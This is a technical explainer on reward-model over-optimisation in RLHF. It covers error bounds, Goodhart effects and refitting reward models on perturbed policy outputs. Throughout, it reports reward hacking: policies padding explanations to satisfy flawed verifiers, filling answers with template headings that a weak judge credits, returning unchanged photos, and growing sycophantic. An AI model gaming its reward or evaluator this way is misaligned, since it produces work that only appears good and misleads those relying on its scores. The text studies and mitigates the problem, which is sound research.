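# Training reward models on perturbations of a policy's own outputs to reduce over-optimisation

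## Policies, reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model is a learned function that estimates how good a machine-learning system's output is. Developers fit it to a limited set of judgements, usually from people, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes much of ChatGPT's success to this technique. Developers of image generators and photo editors also use reward models this way. A reward model can be accurate on its own training examples but badly wrong on the system's later outputs, because training steers the system towards whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake. One remedy is to perturb the system's current outputs with noise or random edits, label the results with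 the judgement or measurement that the designer really cares about, and fit the reward model to those labels. The designer repeats this process on new outputs as the system changes.

### Inputs, outputs and policies

A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. It is usually written π(y|x), the probability that the policy gives output y given input x.

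For a language model, x is a prompt and y is the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses the example of a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. A single policy can give both answers with different probabilities, and training moves probability from one to the other. As Lambert explains, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode. This is simpler than reinforcement learning for games or robots, where each action changes the situation for the next one.

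Outputs can also be numbers. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RetouchIQ*, trained a policy that takes a photograph and an instruction such as "pop more" and returns settings for professional editing software, for instance exposure +0.9 and contrast −30. Numerical outputs have obvious neighbours, such as exposure +0.8, which gives a slightly different edit of the same photograph. A model that always predicts the same number for a given input is still a policy, with all its probability on that number.

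### Why designers replace the true reward

The true reward, which experimenters often call the gold reward, is what the designer wants the policy to maximise, such as an expert's judgement or an exact metric. It is often too expensive to use during training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every output that the policy tries. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a legal brief.

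In other cases the true reward is hard to define, whatever the budget. An instruction to give a photograph an autumn feel has many good answers, differing in tone, warmth and colour balance. Comparing a photo-retouching policy's output with a professional's edit pixel by pixel takes almost no compute, but it penalises every good answer except the one the professional chose. For this reason Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in *RetouchIQ* instead of using a pixel comparison.

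The reward model, r(x, y), also called the proxy or surrogate, takes an input x and an output y and returns a number that stands in for the true reward during training. Developers commonly build one from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that returns a single score. They then fit it in one of two main ways.

### Fitting by scores and fitting by comparisons

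Regression starts from marks. A rater gives output y a score s, and the developer adjusts the reward model's parameters to make this loss as small as possible on average over the dataset:

(r(x, y) − s)²

The loss is the squared difference between the reward model's score r(x, y) and the rater's score s, so an error of two points produces four times the loss of an error of one. For *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators gave each edited image two marks from 1 to 4, one for how faithfully the edit followed the instruction and one for how good the picture looked. The regression version of the model was trained to match the sum of its two predicted marks to a transformed sum of the two human marks.

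Pairwise comparison asks less of the rater, who sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. The loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the output the rater preferred, y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability, under a statistical model from 1952 known as Bradley–Terry, that a rater prefers y⁺. Suppose that y⁺ is the answer naming Ramaphosa and y⁻ the answer naming Zuma. If the reward model gives both the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it puts the right answer two points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. Two points in the wrong direction cost 2.13.

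Comparing responses reveals distinctions that marking them separately misses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds of label on the same responses, and raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs to which they had given equal marks for helpfulness. However, comparisons don't record how good either response is in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding any constant to the scores of all the outputs for one prompt leaves every difference between them, and so the loss, unchanged. A reward model fitted to comparisons can therefore rank two terrible answers correctly without containing any information that both are terrible.

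The evidence on which loss works better is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared regression and pairwise losses on matched data, using one large base model, and found almost no difference. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, regression scored 93.0 and the best pairwise model they trained from scratch scored 92.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with a pool of base models and found regression ahead by a large margin. A developer who already has marks therefore has some reason to use them directly.

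The choice of loss matters less for over-optimisation than it might seem, because both losses are averages over a dataset and neither directly constrains the scores of outputs unlike those in it. Disagreements between raters also affect both losses. In *EditReward*, annotators agreed less about how good a picture looked than about whether it followed the instruction, despite training and a written protocol.

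### The training objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to score well without straying too far from where it began. The starting policy, π₀, is usually a model that already writes fluently or edits competently. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward-model score when inputs come from the training set and outputs from π. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given input it is the sum, over all outputs, of π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when π gives substantial probability to outputs that π₀ almost never produced. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A large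 β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from π₀ to increase its reward. This is the convention of Dandapanthula and colleagues. Lambert and Zhao multiply the penalty by β, so their β is the inverse of this one, and Liu and colleagues call the penalty's weight τ.

The objective has an exact solution:

πᵦ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The best policy, πᵦ, gives each output its starting probability multiplied by exp(β times its score) and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives, for each input, (1/β) · ( log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ πᵦ) ). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals πᵦ, so πᵦ maximises the objective.

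In this solution, an output with zero starting probability stays at zero however high its score. The odds between any two outputs change by a factor of exp(β times the difference in their scores), so for a fixed difference in score, the factor grows exponentially with β. Real training aims at this solution but only approximates it, since nobody can list every possible response.

### One overrated output

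Suppose the policy has three possible answers to the question about South Africa's president. The first is correct, the second is vague, and the third gives a wrong name and cites an invented official source. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third a 2 because of the citation. The starting policy produces the third answer 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the rest of the example follows from the formula.

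| β | Correct answer | Vague answer | Fabricated answer | Mean reward-model score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.765 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 60.7% | 36.1% | 3.3% | 0.853 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 66.3% | 23.9% | 9.8% | 0.978 | 0.783 |
| 4 | 45.0% | 6.0% | 49.1% | 1.461 | 0.479 |
| 8 | 1.6% | under 0.1% | 98.3% | 1.983 | 0.017 |

At first, optimisation raises the true reward, because most of the probability that moves goes from the vague answer to the correct one. The fabricated answer also becomes more likely, but it starts from such a small probability that it has little effect early on. It overtakes the correct answer when β reaches about 3.9 and has nearly all the probability by β = 8, while the reward-model score rises throughout.

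Keeping β small would avoid the collapse, but it would also limit the true reward. In this example, the highest true reward is about 0.79, somewhere between β = 1 and β = 2. With a reward model that scored the fabricated answer correctly, β = 8 would give 0.99. The KL penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from its starting point, so it limits real improvements as well as exploitation of scoring errors.

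Dandapanthula and colleagues computed a case like this with real models. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. The reward came from a judge, another language model instructed to reward agreement with the user. Before optimisation, the policy was wrong 3.1% of the time. Applying the formula with β = 4 raised that to 37.7%. This shows that optimisation can make an error common even if the policy rarely made it at first. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the judge was deliberately biased.

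### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when continued training raises the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls. In the table, it starts between β = 1 and β = 2. Many authors call it reward hacking, or treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may get equally high scores from the reward model on new prompts, without a matching gain in true reward.

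Language models trained against a reward model often learn to write longer, more confident answers, or to repeat rare words that the reward model happens to overrate. In image models, the flaws are easy to see. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies trained against various reward models drifted towards pictures with visible artifacts that still scored highly, and that combining several reward models only partly helped. In *Trust Your Critic* (2026), the reward for an image editor was a weighted sum of two scores, one for following the instruction and one for preserving the rest of the picture. The editor learned to return the original photograph unchanged, which lost marks on the first score but earned a perfect second score. The fault lay in how the designers had combined the scores, and a different formula largely fixed it. Errors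 in a learned reward model are harder to fix because there is no formula to inspect for them, and finding them requires labels on the right outputs.

### On-policy data, off-policy data and calibration

On-policy data are examples generated by the current policy. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as another model, an older version of the policy, or a fixed dataset. *EditReward* trains a reward model on more than 200,000 comparisons of pictures made by a handful of existing image editors, so its data are off-policy for any new editor trained against that reward model.

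Data is on-policy if it was sampled from the policy as it stands at the time, but the policy changes during training. Dandapanthula and colleagues use "on-policy" for samples from the model before optimisation begins. Those samples are on-policy when they are labelled but become off-policy once training has changed the model, so it is always worth saying which version of the policy produced the data.

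Calibration here means adjusting a reward model so that its scores match the true reward in a stated region of outputs. (Statisticians also use the word for predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies.) A reward model fitted only to comparisons needs a zero point before its scores can match the true reward. A claim of calibration has to specify the region because a reward model's error can vary between regions. In the three-answer example, the reward model overrates the starting policy's outputs by 0.02 on average, which most developers would accept, but it is wrong by 0.98 on the outputs of the policy at β = 4.

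## Why a reward model fitted to fixed data fails under optimisation

In the three-answer example, the reward model's average error grew from 0.02 to 0.98 as training moved the policy, although the reward model never changed. In general, how much the error can grow depends on the reward model's error on its training data and how far the policy has moved from those data.

### How error grows as the policy moves

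Write δ(x, y) = r(x, y) − r\*(x, y) for the reward model's error, where r\* is the true reward. A positive δ means that the reward model overrates the output. Let D₀ be the distribution of input–output pairs in the reward model's training data, and D the distribution of pairs that the policy produces. The ratio w = D/D₀ is large for pairs that the policy produces much more often than they occur in the training data. Averaging δ over the policy's outputs gives the same number as averaging w·δ over the training data, a step known as a change of measure. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

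|E_D[δ]| = |E_D₀[w·δ]| ≤ √E_D₀[w²] · √E_D₀[δ²]

The last factor is the root-mean-square (RMS) error on the training distribution, which developers try to make small when they fit the reward model. For the other factor, note that w averages 1 over D₀. Its variance there is the chi-squared divergence, χ²(D ‖ D₀), so its average square is 1 + χ². Therefore

size of the average error under the policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × RMS training error

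Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound for RLHF in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* and call √(1 + χ²) the coverage coefficient. The coefficient equals 1 when the policy's outputs follow the same distribution as the training data.

Suppose the training data in the three-answer example came from the starting policy. The reward model overrates by 2 an answer that makes up 1% of those data, so its RMS error is 0.2. The bound and the actual average error are then as follows.

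| β | √(1 + χ²) | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 9.83 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

The bound is loose at first and almost exact by β = 4. Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when w is proportional to δ, which means the policy has gained probability only where the reward model is wrong. A random change to the policy would rarely do this, but training against the reward model does it systematically because the overrated answer has the highest score.

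The coverage coefficient has no upper limit. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on an output that makes up a share q of the training data, the coefficient is about 1/√q, which is 10 for an output seen 1% of the time and 1,000 for one seen once in a million. If the training data give the output no probability at all, χ² is infinite and the bound doesn't exist, which is why Tang and colleagues have to assume finite coverage. Long outputs make matters worse, because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent choices. A policy that differs from the training data by a factor of only 1.1 at each word has a coefficient of about 14,000 after 200 words. The actual error can't grow like that if scores lie between 0 and 1, since it can never exceed 1. What happens instead is that the bound stops ruling anything out. (The KL divergence grows much more slowly, reaching only 13.8 for the one-in-a-million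 output, so a KL penalty is a loose control on this coefficient.)

Tang and colleagues also separate mismatch in the inputs from mismatch in the outputs. The coefficient is at most the product of one term for each, so when a developer labels one mix of prompts and trains on another, both terms raise this limit. Their full theorem bounds the gap between a policy's true objective and the score a developer measures with a reward model on a finite sample. The bound is the sum of three terms: sampling error, the reward-shift term derived above, and an error from truncating extreme values in the KL penalty. Testing the policy on more prompts with the same reward model reduces the sampling error but not the reward-shift term.

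The developer can reduce the reward-shift term by lowering either the RMS error or its coefficient. Collecting labels on outputs closer to those the policy produces lowers the coefficient, which is the theoretical reason for perturbing the policy's own outputs. The theorem gives no rule for how many labels to collect, and its RMS error is measured against the true reward, which pairwise preferences usually don't reveal.

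### Low training error does not guarantee good outputs

An upper bound might simply be pessimistic. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that this one is not, at least in the worst case. They consider any method that chooses an output using only samples from the starting policy, their probabilities and the reward model's scores. The method competes with a better policy whose coverage, C, is 1 + χ² relative to the starting policy. For any such method and any achievable C of 16 or more, there is a true reward and a reward model with RMS error ε on the starting policy's outputs for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

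¼ · √(C · ε²)

This shortfall in true reward is called regret. With ε = 0.05 and C = 400, it is at least 0.25 on a scale where the best output might score 1. The reward model would look excellent on held-out data from the starting policy, and a better search method could not make up the shortfall, because the information needed to tell good outputs from overrated ones is missing. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but experiments are needed to find out how often real reward models resemble them.

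Huang and colleagues prove a more specific result about best-of-n sampling, which optimises without any training by drawing n outputs from the starting policy and returning the one with the highest reward-model score. A larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a good output, and this part of the regret bound falls roughly as C/n. It also makes it more likely that they include a rare, badly overrated output, and that part grows as √(n · ε²). In some cases the regret does grow at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Even the best choice of n can leave a regret of order ε^(2/3), where an ideal method would achieve order ε. With ε = 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found that accuracy rose with n for a while and then fell, as expected, while the reward-model score of the chosen answers kept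 rising.

A developer might hope for a guarantee in the other direction, that a big enough rise in the reward-model score implies some rise in the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove one. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under the starting policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

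Here χ² measures how far the situations and actions that the optimised policy produces differ from those of the starting policy. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy score must rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations to guarantee any real improvement when χ² is 4, and by more than 4.4 when χ² is 100.

In one traffic simulator, the true reward was short commutes and the proxy was average speed, which correlated well with short commutes when cars drove roughly as people do. The optimised policy had its cars block the motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic sped up while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. Optimising the proxy without restraint also made the true reward worse than the starting policy's in the other four environments tested, which included a language model trained against a learned reward model. Average speed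 wasn't fitted to a dataset, so the problem isn't limited to learned reward models.

### Extrapolation and selection

The bound shows how much error can grow, but it doesn't explain why an optimised policy ends up producing outputs that the reward model overrates. There are two main reasons, and collecting new data helps with one more directly than the other.

Extrapolation error is the error a reward model makes on outputs unlike its training data. If longer answers were better throughout the dataset, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, because the data contain no examples of answers that are too long. This can happen even when the model fits its data well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a regression with very low error on historical data, because those data include almost no cases from the region where it is biased.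 An optimiser that maximises the predicted outcome ends up in that region. The bias comes from regularisation, the standard practice of pulling a model's estimates towards simple values when data are scarce, so the usual precautions against overfitting can cause it.

Selecting outputs by their reward-model score introduces bias even where the training data cover the outputs well. Every reward model scores some outputs too high and others too low, and picking the highest scores favours those scored too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example with one candidate change to a system. The change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement of its effect is unbiased, with random noise of standard deviation e. A rule that accepts any change with a positive measurement will accept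 this one about 16% of the time. Because the rule selects for positive noise, the measurement in those accepted cases is too high by 1.53e on average.

With several candidates, the size of the effect depends on how much of the variation in scores is real. Suppose that a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. If the noise has mean zero, then among outputs with a given score,

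expected true reward = mean + (score − mean) · Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. For the best of ten outputs, the score is 1.54 standard deviations above average, and the true reward is half that far above average on the same scale. For the best of a thousand, the score is 3.24 standard deviations above average, and half of that gain is still real. Under these assumptions, selecting from more outputs keeps raising the true reward, though by less than it raises the score.

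Selecting for high scores does more harm when large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that the outcome depends on whether the true reward or the error has the heavier tail. If extreme true rewards are more common than extreme errors, choosing high scores remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, the benefit disappears, and eventually choosing higher scores lowers the true reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy under a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting policy. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, so the result is a warning about future reward sources.

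New labels deal with extrapolation directly. If the policy has started producing very long answers, labelling some of them adds that region to the training data, and the policy's coverage coefficient falls back towards 1. New labels help against selection only as far as they shrink the leftover error. They reduce the error caused by having too few examples, but not the error caused by a reward model that can't represent some feature of quality. After every refit, the optimiser again favours the outputs that the new reward model overrates.

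### Gao and colleagues' measurements in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how the true reward rises and falls. Measuring it with human raters would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

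They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL and looked for formulas that fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the original) differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it fades and turns into a loss. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a fit to existing data would be. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

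Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold reward peaked higher and fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but was no more prone to over-optimisation, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

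In one of their examples, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, which the proxy preferred by a wide margin but the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the gold score for a single question can fall and then rise again.

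Gao and colleagues connected the two constants to the two causes. They attributed the shortfall in a, compared with the slope of the proxy score, to selection, which they called regressional Goodhart. They attributed most of b to extrapolation, or extremal Goodhart. This led to a prediction about repeated data collection. Suppose that a developer covers the same total distance in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, the gold reward becomes

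R(d) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, offsets part of the loss due to extrapolation. The constant a stays the same, so repeated collection doesn't change the loss due to selection. Gao, posting as leogao, wrote that repeated RLHF should reduce extremal but not regressional Goodhart. When a commenter objected that such effects might not separate neatly, Gao replied that part of regressional Goodhart could be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

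The formula implies that k stages of refitting reach k times the peak gold reward of a single stage, because it assumes each new reward model offers as much room for improvement as the last. That can't continue for long on any task with a best possible answer, so the formula shouldn't be taken as a literal forecast of how much refitting helps. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum k, and they did not run the repeated experiment. Their design also leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what the designer wants, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

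### The same pattern in 2026

Developers now often use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead of fitting a reward model. In rubric-based training, the judge checks each response against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as satisfied. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, this way on medical questions, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had that judge and a stronger one, claude-sonnet-4-6, grade the same responses to questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for training.

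Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The stronger judge's score fell much more steeply on science questions, dropping about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The training judge made many mistakes, nearly all by crediting criteria that the stronger judge rejected. The reverse never happened for more than 3.1% of criteria. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to a science question reached the length limit.

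The stronger judge is also a model and can be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift the judge's curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the other curve rose. A bias that grew as the responses changed could do that, and they can't rule out such a bias from the curves alone, but the templates in the responses make it a less likely explanation.

Unlike the reward models in the 2022 experiments, gpt-4o-mini was not fitted to a dataset for this task, so there is no training distribution to put into the bound. The judge was fixed and made errors that the policy could find. Yang and colleagues tested whether the fixed target mattered by leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each step. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% rather than 28.2% on medical questions, and 57.4% rather than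 50.4% on science. Peak scores hardly changed, and the science score still fell 16.4 points after its peak. Varying the reward slowed the decline but did not correct the judge's mistakes. Correcting them would have required better judgements of the responses the policy was producing.

### Why overestimates do most of the damage

The exact solution from the previous section explains why the errors that matter are nearly all in one direction. Substituting r = r\* + δ gives

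πᵦ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(β·r\*(x, y)) · exp(β·δ(x, y))

Training on the true reward would produce the first two factors on the right, and the error adds the last. With β = 4, overrating an output by 0.5 gives it 7.4 times the weight it should have, while underrating it by 0.5 gives it only 0.14 times that weight. Training therefore makes overrated outputs more common and underrated ones rarer. Losing a good output does some harm, but other good outputs can often take its place.

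*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five outputs, which is small enough to calculate exactly. The policy starts with the probabilities below and is optimised against either proxy A or proxy B.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16.0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
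| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A looks accurate on the starting policy's outputs, which it underrates by only 0.008 on average, with an RMS error of 0.13. It badly overrates outputs d and e, but together they make up only 4% of samples. Optimising against it with the KL-penalised formula raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.666, near β = 6, as probability moves from a and b to c. Increasing β to 20 lowers the true reward to 0.398. Best-of-n reaches 0.680 with 8 candidates, but falls to about 0.29 with 100 and 0.10 with 1,000, where it nearly always returns e.

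Proxy B has its large error on output a, which the policy already produces half the time. The true reward falls from the start of optimisation. Proxy B is a worse reward model than proxy A but easier to repair, since half of all labels on the starting policy's outputs would reveal the mistake. For proxy A, only one label in 25 would fall on d or e, and one in 200 on e.

Wahi also shows that distance alone doesn't determine the harm. Suppose three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but a proxy gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. The average overestimate is 0.33. If the policy moves most of its probability to the first output, its KL divergence from the starting policy is large, at 0.28, but the average overestimate falls to 0.15. If it instead moves slightly towards the second, the KL divergence is only 0.013, but the overestimate rises to 0.40. The change-of-measure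 bound depends on distance because it has to cover the worst direction. Optimisation tends to move in a direction that increases the overestimate, but a given step away from the training data may be harmless.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested the asymmetry in training runs where they could compute the true reward exactly. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to explain decisions made by access-control rules, which allow or block an action depending on ten features of the situation. A program could work out which features determined each decision. The true reward combined precision, the share of the cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of the features in a sufficient reason that the explanation cited. The training rewards came instead from deliberately flawed verifiers, which are programs or models that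 check an answer and return a reward.

One verifier scored explanations only on whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features could never lower the score, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary ones. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough. On held-out cases, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. Another verifier, which rewarded recall and ignored precision, led to the same padding and ended with a score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

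Verifiers that scored too low were often harmless. One used an outdated copy of the rules and underrated explanations by more than 0.3 on average, yet the two policies trained against it finished at 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of those trained on the exact reward. It still ranked explanations mostly in the right order, and the training method used only comparisons between responses to the same case. Random noise in detecting which features an explanation cited also lowered scores on average, but it scrambled the rankings, and with 30% noise the true reward ended at 0.641. Underestimates can therefore do harm too. To account for this, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher and how often its scores gave the policy anything to learn from. For the same amount of misranking reaching the policy, verifiers that overrated explanations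 did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

That ratio is uncertain. On a second implementation it was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Training on the padding verifier gave a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and in seven of them the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the difference was at most 0.096, against 0.218 in the original experiment. Numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters didn't explain the discrepancy. One model, Phi-3.5-mini, had seemed immune because it started with too little skill to learn to exploit the verifier's errors. When the researchers raised its initial true reward from 0.672 to 0.764, the difference grew from 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.087, even though the verifier was just as wrong as before.

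## How training on perturbations of the current predictions works

The error bound in the previous section grows with the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's outputs. A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from that data, but *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that it doesn't correct errors in the reward. The alternative is to update the training data as the policy changes.

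### The procedure

1. Run the current policy on a batch of N inputs and record its output for each.
2. Make M altered copies of each output by adding noise or random edits.
3. Score every altered copy with the true reward.
4. Fit the reward model to these labels, with or without recent labels from earlier rounds.
5. Hold the reward model fixed and take k training steps with the policy, stopping early if the policy has moved more than a set distance.
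6. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

Each round requires N × M labels, with M labels for each of the N inputs. M should be greater than one because training the policy depends on how the reward changes when the output changes and the input stays the same. With only one label per input, the reward model has to separate that effect from differences between inputs.

The closest match to this procedure is a 2015 algorithm called MORE (Model-based Relative Entropy Stochastic Search), though no single paper introduced the procedure for all kinds of policy. *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control* (Hüttenrauch and Neumann, 2022) describes and improves MORE. The policy in MORE is a Gaussian distribution over a list of numbers, such as the settings of a robot's controller. Each iteration draws samples from the Gaussian, scores them with the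 true objective and fits a quadratic reward model to the scores. It then computes the Gaussian that does best on the reward model while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the previous Gaussian. There is only one task, so N is 1, and the perturbations come from the policy's own randomness.

### Perturbations and labels

If a policy outputs numbers, the simplest way to perturb its prediction is to add Gaussian noise. *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates* (Shirobokov, Kagan and colleagues, 2020) instead spreads its samples evenly through a small box around the current values. Photo-editing settings can be perturbed similarly, and Wu and colleagues trained their retouching reward model partly on perturbed edits.

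When a policy outputs a sequence of actions, adding independent noise at every time step gives a robot a jerky path that no sensible policy would produce. Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025) instead add smooth random bumps to the sequence in *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*. Each bump has a random centre, a random height, and a width between a sixteenth and a quarter of the sequence.

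Text has no obvious equivalent of a small amount of noise. Swapping random words mostly produces broken sentences, which a trained policy rarely writes, so labels on them add little coverage. It is better to cut a response at a random point and have the policy regenerate the rest. The result is still something the policy could have written, and a later cut changes less of the response.

The labels can come from any source that the designer trusts more than the reward model:

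- An exact metric, such as a program that counts the objects in a generated picture.
- A simulator or an optimisation solver, which may take minutes for each label.
- An expert, such as the physician who reviews a clinical note.
- A stronger model that costs too much to run on every training output.

The source has to score the altered output, because random changes sometimes improve an output. If the designer assumes that every altered copy is worse than the original, the reward model will learn that the policy's current output is the best.

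### Why local accuracy can be enough

Policy training uses the reward model to decide which small change to make next, so the reward model only has to be right about differences between nearby outputs. This is much easier than being right about every output. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang et al., 2022) makes the same argument for fitting a separate local loss around each training example.

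Take a policy that outputs one number, y = μ + σz, where μ is its prediction for some input, σ is the scale of its noise and z is a standard normal random number. Training adjusts μ to raise the expected reward. If μ increases slightly, the logarithm of the probability density at y changes at the rate (y − μ)/σ², which equals z/σ. Weighting each reward by that rate and averaging gives the gradient of the expected reward:

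gradient = E[ r(μ + σz) · z ] / σ

If outputs with positive noise tend to score better than outputs with negative noise, the average is positive and training raises μ.

As before, write r = r\* + δ, the true reward plus the reward model's error. The error in the gradient is E[δ · z]/σ. Since z averages zero, subtracting the mean of δ doesn't change this expression, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

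size of the gradient error ≤ SD(δ) / σ

where SD(δ) is the standard deviation of the reward model's error over the policy's own noise.

A constant error therefore does no harm. A reward model that overrates every nearby output by 10 points, give or take 0.05, has a gradient error of at most 0.1 when σ is 0.5. The constant can also differ between inputs, because the calculation applies to each input separately. This means a reward model fitted to comparisons can be used, even though its scores have no zero point. Errors on distant outputs usually matter little, since only about one output in 1.7 million falls more than 5σ from μ. The same bound holds for the length of the gradient error when the output is a list of numbers with independent noise of scale σ.

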